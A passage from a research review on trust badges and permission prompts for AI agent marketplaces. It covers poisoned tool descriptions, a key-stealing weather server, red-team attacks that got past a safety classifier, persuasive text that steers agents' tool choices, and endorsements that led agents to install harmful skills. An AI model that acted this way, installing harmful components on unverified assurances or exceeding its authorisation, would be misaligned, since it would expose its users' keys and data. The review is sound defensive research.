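Thompson and colleagues also tested whether a more prominent sign would help. They showed 1,180 Americans a picture of Google's log-in page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service, and 85% identified the site as Google when asked. Six redesigns of the address bar, each meant to draw attention to the real domain, did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in.

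In another survey of 1,242 people in the United States and Britain, researchers changed the country code beside a familiar company's name, for example to Russia's. No more than 8% of people in any group remarked on the change. Ian Carroll's second "Stripe, Inc" would probably have fooled most users even if browsers had shown where he registered it.

### What people take a padlock to mean

People who do notice a sign may misread it. The two largest surveys on the padlock seem to disagree about how often this happens.

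In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) had 733 Chrome users explain in their own words what the green padlock meant, just after the users had visited an encrypted site. Only about 3% wrote that it vouched for the site itself. But in *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) gave 1,880 Americans a list of possible meanings and let them choose several. Only 11% chose connection security alone, and 30% didn't choose it at all. About half chose "it is safe to enter data on this web site".

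Much of this gap comes from who took each survey and how the question was asked. The 2016 volunteers heard about the survey largely through technology news sites, and about 90% were men. They answered an open question, which collects only what comes to mind first. More than a third of their answers mentioned security in general terms, such as "secure page", which could refer to the connection or to the business behind it. The 3% is therefore a minimum. The later figure may be too high, because a list can suggest meanings that people wouldn't have thought of.

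Felt and colleagues also asked 596 people about the plain white page icon that Chrome then showed on unencrypted sites. Only 21% knew it meant a lack of security. A few thought it meant the page was secure, and 9% mistook it for the website's own logo.

Browser warnings were clearer when they stated the risk in words. When Google's researchers put "http" beside a black warning circle, 40% of respondents said they would feel "not at all safe" on the site, compared with 58% when the same circle appeared beside "not secure". A marketplace could apply this finding by labelling unaudited components in plain language instead of leaving a blank space where a badge would be.

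The 2022 survey also measured how an icon affects people's intentions. Respondents saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a neutral settings icon, or no icon, and rated how trustworthy the shop seemed.

| Version | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would probably continue with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% | 74% |
| Settings icon | 23% | 53% |
| No icon | 26% | 50% |

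Even when asked directly about trust, people mentioned a missing padlock much less often than a visible one. Among those shown no padlock, only 17% of the people who mentioned its absence said they would continue, compared with 61% of those who did not. These figures suggest that roughly a fifth of all shoppers would notice the missing padlock and decide against ordering. The real proportion is probably lower, because a survey makes people examine a page they would normally hurry past, and they can say they would stop without having to give up a purchase.

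The respondents then saw Chrome's information panel, which states that the connection is secure. Among those who had remarked on the missing padlock, the share willing to order rose from 17% to 78%, although the panel didn't show whether the shop was honest. A "verified publisher" badge could reassure the developer about the weather tool in the same way.

A false sense of safety may also affect what people do. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ma and others in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when signs of HTTPS were present. A visible padlock can therefore give people unjustified confidence, even though they can overlook a missing one.

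### Warnings that interrupt

Users have to respond to a warning page before they can continue, so it doesn't depend on their noticing something in a corner of the screen, but they may still not read it. At the end of their test, Dhamija and colleagues had the browser display a small window about a certificate that no recognised authority had signed, with acceptance preselected. Fifteen of the 22 participants clicked "OK" without reading it, and only one could explain what he had just agreed to or refused.

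*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) compared several certificate warnings in a laboratory study with 100 participants. The researchers' own two designs and the Firefox 3 warning stopped more people than the Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 warnings. Many people in every group still continued past the warning, and the researchers concluded that the browser should usually decide for the user.

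*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported more encouraging figures from ordinary browsing, based on more than 25 million warnings displayed in Firefox and Chrome.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users continued past |
|---|---|
| Malware or phishing, Firefox | About 10% |
| Malware or phishing, Chrome | About 25% |
| Certificate problem, Firefox | About 33% |
| Certificate problem, Chrome | About 67% |

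People obeyed most malware and phishing warnings, contrary to the common belief that users ignore them all. The figures are shares of warnings rather than people, so someone who continues to the same office website every morning may be counted many times.

Chrome's and Firefox's certificate warnings had similar purposes, but users continued past Chrome's twice as often. The gap could reflect the warnings' design, or differences between the browsers' users and the sites they visit. Chrome's developers tested six alternative designs on 130,754 displayed warnings, and a copy of Firefox's version closed part of the gap. A later redesign gave the safe choice a prominent button and made the option to continue less obvious. It raised the share of users who turned back from about a third to more than half, although many still didn't understand what the warning was about.

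Many certificate warnings come from harmless mistakes, such as a site owner's failure to renew a certificate, and someone who continues to such a site may lose nothing. A high rate of continuing past warnings therefore isn't always a sign of carelessness. Browser data doesn't show which of these decisions were harmless and which were dangerous. Malware warnings are more often right, which may be one reason people obey them more.

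This matters for components because, in the earlier calculation for two large sites, only about one in fifteen skills that a sandbox test flagged was malicious. If each flag produced a full-page warning, users who always continued would usually come to no harm, so they would have little reason to stop when a warning was correct.

### Repeated warnings

Habituation is the decline in people's response to something they see repeatedly. Most of the experiments above can't measure it, because each participant saw a warning only once or twice. Schechter and colleagues noted that their full-page warning was new to nearly everyone, and that people might take less notice as it became familiar.

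In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps, some of which triggered warnings about risky permissions. Compliance with the warnings fell substantially over that time. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing, which suggests that part of the decline came from people getting used to how the warning looked. Installing phone apps is the task in these studies most similar to installing an agent component.

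*Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* tested the kind of picture whose absence Schechter's bank customers had overlooked. It found that neither habituation nor higher pay for participants nor stronger hints about security changed how well the picture worked. This is compatible with habituation weakening warnings, because a warning that most people obey at first can lose much of its effect, whereas people rarely check for the picture even at first.

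### What is likely to carry over to marketplaces

Few people notice when a trust badge is missing, and of the browser findings this is the most likely to apply to component marketplaces. The studies behind it used different methods with different weaknesses. Bank customers ignored a missing padlock even though their own accounts were at risk, and Chrome users behaved almost identically whether or not the browser showed a company name. In a survey that asked about trust, only about a quarter of respondents mentioned that the padlock was gone. People probably overlooked these changes because they were concentrating on the task they had come to do, and people do that outside browsers too.

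A full-page warning before installation would probably stop more people than a missing badge. For websites, Thompson and colleagues recommend such warnings over passive signs. But compliance rates for browser warnings varied widely with the design and the type of threat, so they are unlikely to apply to skills. Browsers' malware warnings are also probably more accurate than any current audit of skills, which makes similar compliance rates less likely.

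Applying these findings to component marketplaces remains an inference, because the participants were visiting websites, not installing components. A badge may work better in a marketplace for two reasons. Bank customers log in routinely and already trust their bank, whereas someone choosing a weather tool has to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar developer. A marketplace may also list several tools together, which makes a missing badge easier to notice than on the web, where users see one site at a time.

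Developers may also know more about security than bank customers do, but this may help them less than expected, since the fake bank fooled a security expert too. Dhamija and colleagues found no link between computer experience and skill at spotting fakes, although their study of 22 people was too small to rule one out.

A marketplace could test the inference with Google's method by hiding the badges from a small random group of visitors and comparing the components they install with those everyone else installs. To learn whether the badges protect anyone, it would also have to count how many of the installed components later turn out to be harmful.

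## How people judge agent components and approve agents' actions

*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can judge tool servers from their marketplace pages. One platform labelled the paper's planted server safe.

### Choosing from a marketplace page

The researchers built an imitation marketplace with 13 tool servers, each with a description, source code and set-up instructions. Of the four malicious servers, one had a poisoned description, one misused another server's tools, one would change after approval, and one relied on harmful instructions from an outside source. The server with the poisoned description was a weather service that also stole access keys.

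The 20 participants were mostly developers, researchers and students. Six worked in security, and 18 already knew something about the Model Context Protocol. The participants first chose servers for a trip-planning agent, without being warned of any danger. Fifteen (75%) picked at least one malicious server.

Participants chose about three servers each, and three random picks from the 13 would include a malicious one 71% of the time. The result therefore gives no sign that participants' choices protected them or that they were especially drawn to the malicious servers. One participant said he had concentrated on what the servers could do, as the task required.

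The researchers then told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. Eight people found none, and one found all four. Together they made 23 of 80 possible correct identifications, or 29%. Someone who named four servers at random would find 31% of the malicious ones on average. Song and colleagues don't report how many harmless servers people wrongly accused, so it is unclear how much of the 29% reflects skill. Expertise seemed to help. The six security workers made 13 of 24 possible identifications and the other participants made 10 of 56, although one security worker found none.

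Fourteen participants relied mainly on the source code, where they looked for file operations, outside connections and disguised code. These checks suit ordinary software but can miss an attack written in plain language. Three participants had a language model read the code. The model found suspicious functions in two of the malicious servers, but one of the three reported that it treated instructions to misuse another server's tools as a normal description.

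Nobody could explain all four attacks, even after learning which servers were malicious. Only one person correctly explained the server that would change after approval.

In interviews afterwards, at least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's assurances increased their trust and made them less vigilant. This is a reason to worry about badges on malicious components, but the evidence is self-reported, and the researchers didn't show participants the same server with and without a badge. Participants also knew that the marketplace was a simulation, so a bad choice couldn't harm them.

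### Approving commands

After installation, many hosts ask the user to approve the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share.

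To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. During each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

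The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that checks each action) decides what to block. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The table combines the two results. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the decisions differed, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
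|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. A human reviewer and a classifier can miss the same things, just as several auditing models can.

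The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the likely cause, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

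There is more reason to be cautious about the classifier's 89%. Anthropic supplies the classifier and published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind the classifier is designed to stop. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

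The 13.6% figure may be too low for people working on their own machines, since the testers had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users weren't assigned to the modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

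### What practitioners report

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. On another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. A third said they skim requests, and a fifth said they approve by default.

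These self-reports from volunteers are more useful for understanding how people decide than for measuring how often they catch a dangerous request. Three-quarters said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and two-thirds said they were less willing to approve something that didn't fit the task. Nearly all (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access. That is reasonable when the danger is a deleted file, but the first step in stealing a developer's cloud keys is to read them.

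A third of respondents said that they had become less careful over time, and 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. A trust badge could therefore affect which permissions people grant as well as which components they choose. For example, someone who installed the weather tool because of its badge might also approve its later requests more readily.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. These included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, as well as demonstrated attacks and design weaknesses. Problems with users' review of actions were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, either by the user or through the settings. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave too little information, and some reports involved both problems.

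One of their examples shows how little an approval prompt can reveal. An agent asks to run the standard command for building a program, and the user approves. The project depends on a malicious package, which reads the user's private login key and changes the terminal's settings. The prompt displays the command accurately but does not mention the key.

The reports show that automatic approval and uninformative prompts have both contributed to harm. Some of the 80 users had probably switched prompts off because there were too many to answer, so the two problems are hard to separate. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people post about lost files but not about the times they refused a bad command.

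### Narrower permissions and standing rules

Hosts can reduce the number of prompts by letting each answer cover more cases. Many offer an "Always Allow" button, but it usually applies to a whole tool, so someone who clicks it to let an agent search one project folder may also let it search every other folder.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which offers users narrower choices. It might offer to let the agent read files in the current folder, or send one brochure to one recipient. The agent can then repeat that kind of action without asking, but ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent goes further. Users can also write absolute rules, such as a ban on sending a certain tax document to anyone.

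Sixteen people tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour. Before the test, 13 reported using "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and three said they read prompts carefully. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and gave a tool lasting permission in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

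This suggests that people will use narrower permissions if the host offers them. It doesn't show that they became safer, because Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused when the agent overstepped its task, which it did in four of the six comparison tasks. One author also moderated every session, which may have made participants more favourable to the new design.

The researchers also replayed 50 real agent sessions and counted 291 actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode flagged six, because it is designed to flag actions that are dangerous in themselves. Deleting a folder, for example, can be normal work, and auto mode had no record of which project the user had meant. The counts depend on ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so they show that the two tools have different purposes more than they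 show which is better. ConLeash also assumes that tool servers are not malicious, so it does not cover the thief's weather server.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people could set useful rules in advance. In August, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

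Participants in one group approved or refused every action themselves. In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model decided when to ask | Set rules in advance |
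|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. The difference from the group that approved each action remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with the model did not. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the agent's requests. They approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in their group. Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems.

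Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because a ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted as well as the lounge pass. The higher approval rate is harder to explain, because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the remaining decisions came disproportionately from more permissive people. Yan therefore doesn't claim that writing rules made anyone more willing to approve.

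Some of the excess actions may also have been welcome. In the group that decided on each action, 30 of 34 people allowed the agent to phone the airport and confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the group refused 68% of the excess actions. Approving something slightly outside a simulated task is a much smaller mistake than approving the theft of a password.

### Whether better prompts would be enough

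Anthropic's test supports the view that people can't be the main safeguard. The commands were clearly dangerous, so an attentive reader could have recognised the danger from the prompts, but most testers approved them. Adding more text wouldn't help someone who has stopped reading. People still approved about 83% early in the session, before much fatigue could have built up.

There is also evidence that people decide better when the question is more meaningful. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what appears on their screens. But a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point of the task, so the 39% rate is a poor measure of their ability to recognise an attack.

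Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and the group asked to approve each action refused 59.6% of the excessive ones. The gap between this figure and Anthropic's 13.6% can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the studies differed in other ways. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's session was also short, and the tasks and participants were different. None of these experiments isolated the effect of wording, which would require showing some people the raw command and others its consequences, with the same number of prompts and equally rare dangerous commands in both groups.

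Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people are necessary but that current products use them badly. They reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working and that none relied on a model to infer what the user intended. They took this as evidence that automation wasn't ready. That evidence has since weakened, because in August Anthropic made auto mode, which checks actions against the user's intentions, the default for several of its plans.

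They argue more convincingly that a model can't determine with certainty what a user wants if the user hasn't said. For example, no classifier can establish for certain whether the developer wants an agent to read her bank transactions while it plans a trip. Anthropic's test doesn't contradict this, because a clearly dangerous command is dangerous regardless of who asked for it.

Both views are partly right, and how often people have to decide matters most. People are poor at checking long series of nearly identical commands, so software should handle most of them. A host can then ask fewer questions, limit them to matters that depend on what the user wants, and describe the consequences. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way. In their build example, it would run the command without a prompt, but stop and ask the user when the package tried to read the login key. It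 also holds back file changes until the user reviews them, although this helps only if the user notices the bad change.

### Why trusting a component is a different decision

An approval prompt covers one action and appears when the user knows what she wants done, so she can judge whether deleting a particular folder makes sense for the task. When the developer installs the weather tool, she accepts everything it may do later, including in versions its publisher hasn't written yet. She has to judge a publisher she doesn't know, and his code, without a specific action to consider.

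Deciding carefully whether to install a tool doesn't settle whether to approve its actions, and vice versa. If the weather tool's own program steals the keys, the only prompt the developer sees may be a request for Thursday's forecast, which she would be right to approve. Even perfect attention to prompts couldn't make up for installing the tool.

An action can be unsafe even when the component that performs it is trustworthy. The user of a trustworthy email tool still has to check the recipient, and a trust badge on the tool could make her less likely to do so.

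The tests also differ in who wrote the text that participants read. In those by Anthropic, Yan, and Li and colleagues, none of it came from a dishonest publisher. A marketplace page is advertising, and a dishonest publisher will design one to look ordinary. Of the experiments here, only the one by Song and colleagues included such pages. Their study also comes closest to the choice a trust badge is supposed to improve, but it had only 20 participants and didn't compare badges. The results for approval prompts come from far larger samples, but they can't make up for those limits.

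### What a trial of a trust indicator would have to measure

A realistic trial would recruit people who install components for their own work, give them a task and not mention security. It would randomly assign them to marketplaces that differ only in their trust indicator. One could have no indicator, another a badge on audited components, and another a plain label on components that nobody has audited. The malicious components would contain a harmless stand-in for the attack, so the trial could record when someone installs one without hurting anyone.

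The trial would also have to include mistakes by the auditor, so that some malicious tools have the badge and some harmless ones lack it. Otherwise, the trial would measure how people respond to a perfect audit, which doesn't exist.

Let *m* be the chance that someone installs a given malicious tool when the marketplace shows no indicators. Once the marketplace has badges, let *u* be that chance if the tool lacks one and *v* the chance if it has one. If a share *e* of malicious tools obtain the badge, the average chance of installing one is

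*ev* + (1 − *e*)*u*.

The badge protects people only if this is lower than *m*. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 20%, a missing badge reduces the chance to 16%, and a false badge raises it to 30%. The badge helps if fewer than about 29% of malicious tools obtain it, and does harm above that. Tests of audits can estimate *e*, but only a trial with people can measure the other three values. The smaller the effect of a missing badge, the more accurate the audit has to be.

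As well as counting the malicious tools people install, the trial should count the useful, harmless tools they reject and record whether they finish the job, because people could avoid every malicious tool by installing nothing. It should also record which requests they approve after installation, since a badge might make them approve dangerous requests they would otherwise have refused.

The hardest choice in designing a trial of badges is how many malicious components to include. In the marketplace that Song and colleagues built, nearly a third of the listings were malicious. If a badge cut the share of people who picked a malicious server from 75% to 37.5%, a trial with fewer than 30 people in each group would probably detect it. But a trial with so many malicious listings would not show how people behave when attacks are rare. The large survey of seven registries found a malicious share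 of 0.27%. At that share, a trial with one randomly chosen skill per person would need more than 17,000 people in each group to detect the same relative reduction.

Only a marketplace or a host maker could run a trial of that size. Researchers could estimate how people react to true, false and missing badges in a smaller experiment, and a marketplace could then check whether the effect persists among ordinary visitors. The field trial would need to last weeks, because people who look at a new badge on the first day may ignore it after their twentieth installation.

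## How AI agents themselves respond to trust signals

Often no person sees a trust indicator when an agent chooses a tool. The developer may look at the weather tool's badge when she installs it, but afterwards her agent picks a tool for each request by itself. Other agents run with nobody watching. An agent in a software pipeline starts work whenever someone changes the code, an assistant in a company's message channel shows people only its replies, and an agent behind a website takes its instructions from another program. In these cases, an indicator can work only if the agent or its host acts on it.

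### What an agent reads when it chooses

*The Router Within* (2026) describes how Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let the model choose skills by name and description. The skill's publisher writes both.

In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these fields leave out. For each of 75 tasks, they had search software look for the right skill among about 80,000 candidates. Experts had identified the skills each task needed. The table gives the share of tasks for which the software ranked a correct skill first.

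| Search software | Full text of each skill | Name and description only | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small search model | 56.0% | 18.7% | 37.3 |
| Large search model | 64.0% | 25.3% | 38.7 |
| Large search model, with a second model that reorders the results | 68.0% | 24.0% | 44.0 |

These were search models, not agents, and the collection contained many near-duplicates, so an agent choosing among a dozen installed skills would probably lose less. Richer descriptions recovered much of the loss. After a language model rewrote the correct skills' descriptions from their full text, the share of tasks in which three search systems ranked a correct skill first rose from 24–27% to 53–61%. But only the correct skills received new descriptions, so they may have stood out from the rest.

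Omitting this text is a security problem because it includes the instructions that determine what a skill does. An agent that chooses the weather tool by its description has no more evidence of the theft than the developer had on the marketplace page.

Agents also choose skills while working on a task. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three models on 82 tasks with the relevant skills installed, then added irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and in about half the runs they opened none. When the models only had to choose skills, without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones from the same large collection.

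The bank customers who did not notice that the padlock was missing were also concentrating on something else. The causes may be quite different for agents, and Liu and colleagues did not test trust indicators, but their result is a reason to doubt that an agent would reliably look for one while working on a task. A host could instead select skills and check their provenance in a separate step before the task begins.

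### Praise, popularity and familiar names

Publishers can influence an agent's choice of skill with a single sentence. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, copied 100 skills from ClawHub and added one sentence to each copy's description. The sentence was an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, a command to use it, a claim that it was actively maintained, or a claim that it was trustworthy and secure. Four models, including GPT-5, then chose between the original and the copy for ordinary tasks, and picked the copy in 77.6% of trials on average. Exaggerations and commands worked best, but the claims about maintenance and security also shifted choices. The added sentence made the description longer, which may explain part of the preference.

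In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), a small OpenAI model had to call one of two tools in each trial. Wang presented every pair in both orders and added neutral filler to control for length. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition raised the share of trials in which the model picked the tool that had it.

| Added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
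| A superlative, such as "world-class" | +31 | +39 |
| A claim that the tool is popular | +18 | +16 |
| A claim that experts vouch for it | +7 | +24 |
| A promise of delighted users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable technical specification | +28 | +40 |

Specifications and superlatives influenced the models about equally. With all four kinds of praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose limits were too small for the job in 51% of trials, up from 16%. Wang set the hypotheses in advance but calls the results provisional because independent raters have not yet checked the phrases. In three further areas of use, the combined praise still worked, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect.

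Praise almost never led the models to choose a tool that asked for data the task didn't need. This is mildly reassuring about the weather tool, but the requests in that test explicitly said that no personal data was necessary, and the tools openly asked for the data, which a tool designed to steal it would not do.

Familiar names may matter too, though the evidence is less direct. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on groups of five interchangeable online services, such as weather services. An even spread would have required moving 25% to 37% of each model's choices to other providers. The best predictor of a choice was how closely the service's description matched the request, so names were not the main cause. However, extra training on text that repeatedly mentioned one service strengthened a model's preference for it. A provider could therefore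 gain a kind of reputation from a model's training data without any marketplace having checked the provider.

In shopping experiments, claims that resembled evidence easily overcame a well-known brand's advantage. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) kept product specifications identical and added persuasive text to an invented brand. Evidence-like claims, such as clinical trials or customer testimonials, ended the real brand's dominance 50% to 73% of the time, compared with 10% to 13% for sales pressure such as claims of scarcity.

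Platform labels also affect which products and tools models choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomly assigned an "Overall Pick" badge to products in a simulated shop. The badge raised the selection rate of an otherwise unchanged product to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while "sponsored" tags lowered it. In an exploratory test by Wang, a "Sponsored" label on a tool reduced its share of selections by 26 to 34 percentage points with four of five models. A general warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6.

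Agents take labels into account and discount advertising that is marked as such. But a dishonest publisher will leave "sponsored" out of a description and may well write "verified" in it. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), models have no verifiable basis for judging a tool beyond the wording of its description. If the host passes a marketplace's badge to the model as text, the publisher can imitate it.

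### The endorsement experiment

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes the most direct test of how agents respond to assurances about skills. The researchers asked agents to install harmful skills from a simulated marketplace. In one condition the agent received only the request, and in the other a security or review skill had first produced a favourable assessment. The researchers ran 401 trials per model in each condition and counted a trial only if the agent installed the harmful skill.

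| Model | Installed without endorsement | Installed after endorsement | Rate after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 401 | 101 of 401 | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 401 | 401 of 401 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 401 | 387 of 401 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22 of 401 | 392 of 401 | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0 of 401 | 401 of 401 | 100% |

On average, the rate rose from 1.1% to 83.9%, a change far too large to be due to chance. Xie and colleagues describe the endorsement as an audit result or statement of trust that made the installation look safer, but they do not give its wording. The agents treated it as a reason to proceed, although it was no evidence that the skill they installed was safe. That skill was harmful, so the endorsement was either wrong or about something else.

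The experiment does not show why the agents refused before the endorsement. They may have recognised the danger, or they may have refused any skill that nobody had reviewed. Requests to install harmless skills would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the comparison covers only harmful ones. It also lacks a condition with neutral text in place of the endorsement, so some of the effect could come from simply adding text.

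Another part of the same benchmark suggests that context alone can affect whether models approve risky requests. Ten models were given such requests in areas such as privacy and finance. They approved 15.7% on average after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% after favourable advice that did not authorise anything. In a subset of 52 cases, they approved 18.4% after a review that reported plain findings, close to the 14.6% they approved after unrelated material. A label that lists what an auditor found may therefore be less risky than one that gives a favourable verdict, although nobody has tested this with marketplace labels.

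The endorsement came from a skill that the agent had used immediately before the decision, whereas a marketplace badge is one detail on a page of competing tools, so the agent may overlook it. But a badge from the marketplace itself could carry more authority than a review by an unknown skill. The shopping results suggest that agents would favour tools with a badge, but the size of the effect for skills is unknown.

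If agents responded to a badge as strongly as to an endorsement, even a fairly accurate audit could do harm. Under the earlier formula for people, a badge is harmful if it raises the average chance of installing a malicious tool above *m*, the chance without any indicators. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, *m* was 5.5% and the chance after an endorsement was 97.8%. Even if the model refused every malicious skill without a badge, it would install more malicious skills than before once over 5.5/97.8, or about 5.6%, of them obtained one. For the other four models, *m* was zero in the experiment, so false badges could only add malicious installations. The badge would then be useful for letting agents install good skills, which the experiment did not measure.

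### Whether newer models do better

Resistance to one kind of reassurance doesn't reliably carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a quarter as many endorsed skills as Opus 4.5, but in the test of risky approvals, favourable advice raised its approval rate by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for Opus 4.5. The same test found that favourable advice raised GPT-5.5's approval rate by 14.7 points, while GPT-5.4's fell by 2.2.

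The results on descriptions are similarly mixed. Blankenstein and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely reacted to any single kind of praise, but it chose a full sales description over a neutral one in about 68% of trials. A more capable model may read more critically, but it can't tell from the text alone whether an audit took place. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026.

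### A check that the host enforces

The alternative is to keep the decision away from the model. Before any text from a component reaches the context, the host verifies its signature and applies a policy that the operator (whoever runs the agent) has set. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* sets out such a procedure for skills:

1. The host reads the skill's manifest, a structured file that declares its signer, permissions and verification level. It rejects the skill if a required field is missing or an unknown one appears.
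2. It looks for the signer on the operator's list of trusted signers.
3. It verifies that the signature matches both the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. It confirms that this signer may approve skills of this sensitivity and verification level, and that the user may load them.
5. It registers the declared permissions, which it will enforce later.

If any step fails, the host refuses the skill and logs the refusal. The operator first locks the list of signers, and the host then completes these steps before the session reads any outside material. A skill's description cannot influence the result because no model reads it at this stage.

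If a skill is signed but unverified, the host requires a person's approval before each irreversible action. If nobody answers in time, the host treats the request as refused. Unattended deployments need this default because the agent would otherwise either wait forever or proceed without approval.

Refusing an action gives less protection than refusing to load the component. Once an unverified skill has loaded, its text is in the context and can affect the agent's answers even if the host blocks every email and payment. Phan's rule for unattended deployments would also prevent this, because it refuses unverified skills before they load.

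| | Badge that the model reads | Check that the host enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The model, each time it chooses | The operator, in a rule set beforehand |
| What a publisher needs to fake approval | A sentence in the description | A trusted signer's key, or that signer's mistake |
| Effect of persuasive text | It can imitate or outweigh the badge | None on the check |
| An unapproved component when nobody is present | The model may still use it | The host refuses it |
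| A useful component that nobody has audited | The model can still choose it | The operator has to make an exception |

A host could use both, removing whatever fails its policy and letting the model choose among the rest. Wang suggests listing each remaining tool's abilities and limits in fixed fields, hiding the publisher's sales text and varying the order. With such fields and no sales text, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool that could do the job in 88% of trials, compared with 49% when the weaker tool was praised in ordinary prose. The fields would help only if someone had checked their contents, and the experiment did not cover such checks.

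### Harmful components with valid signatures

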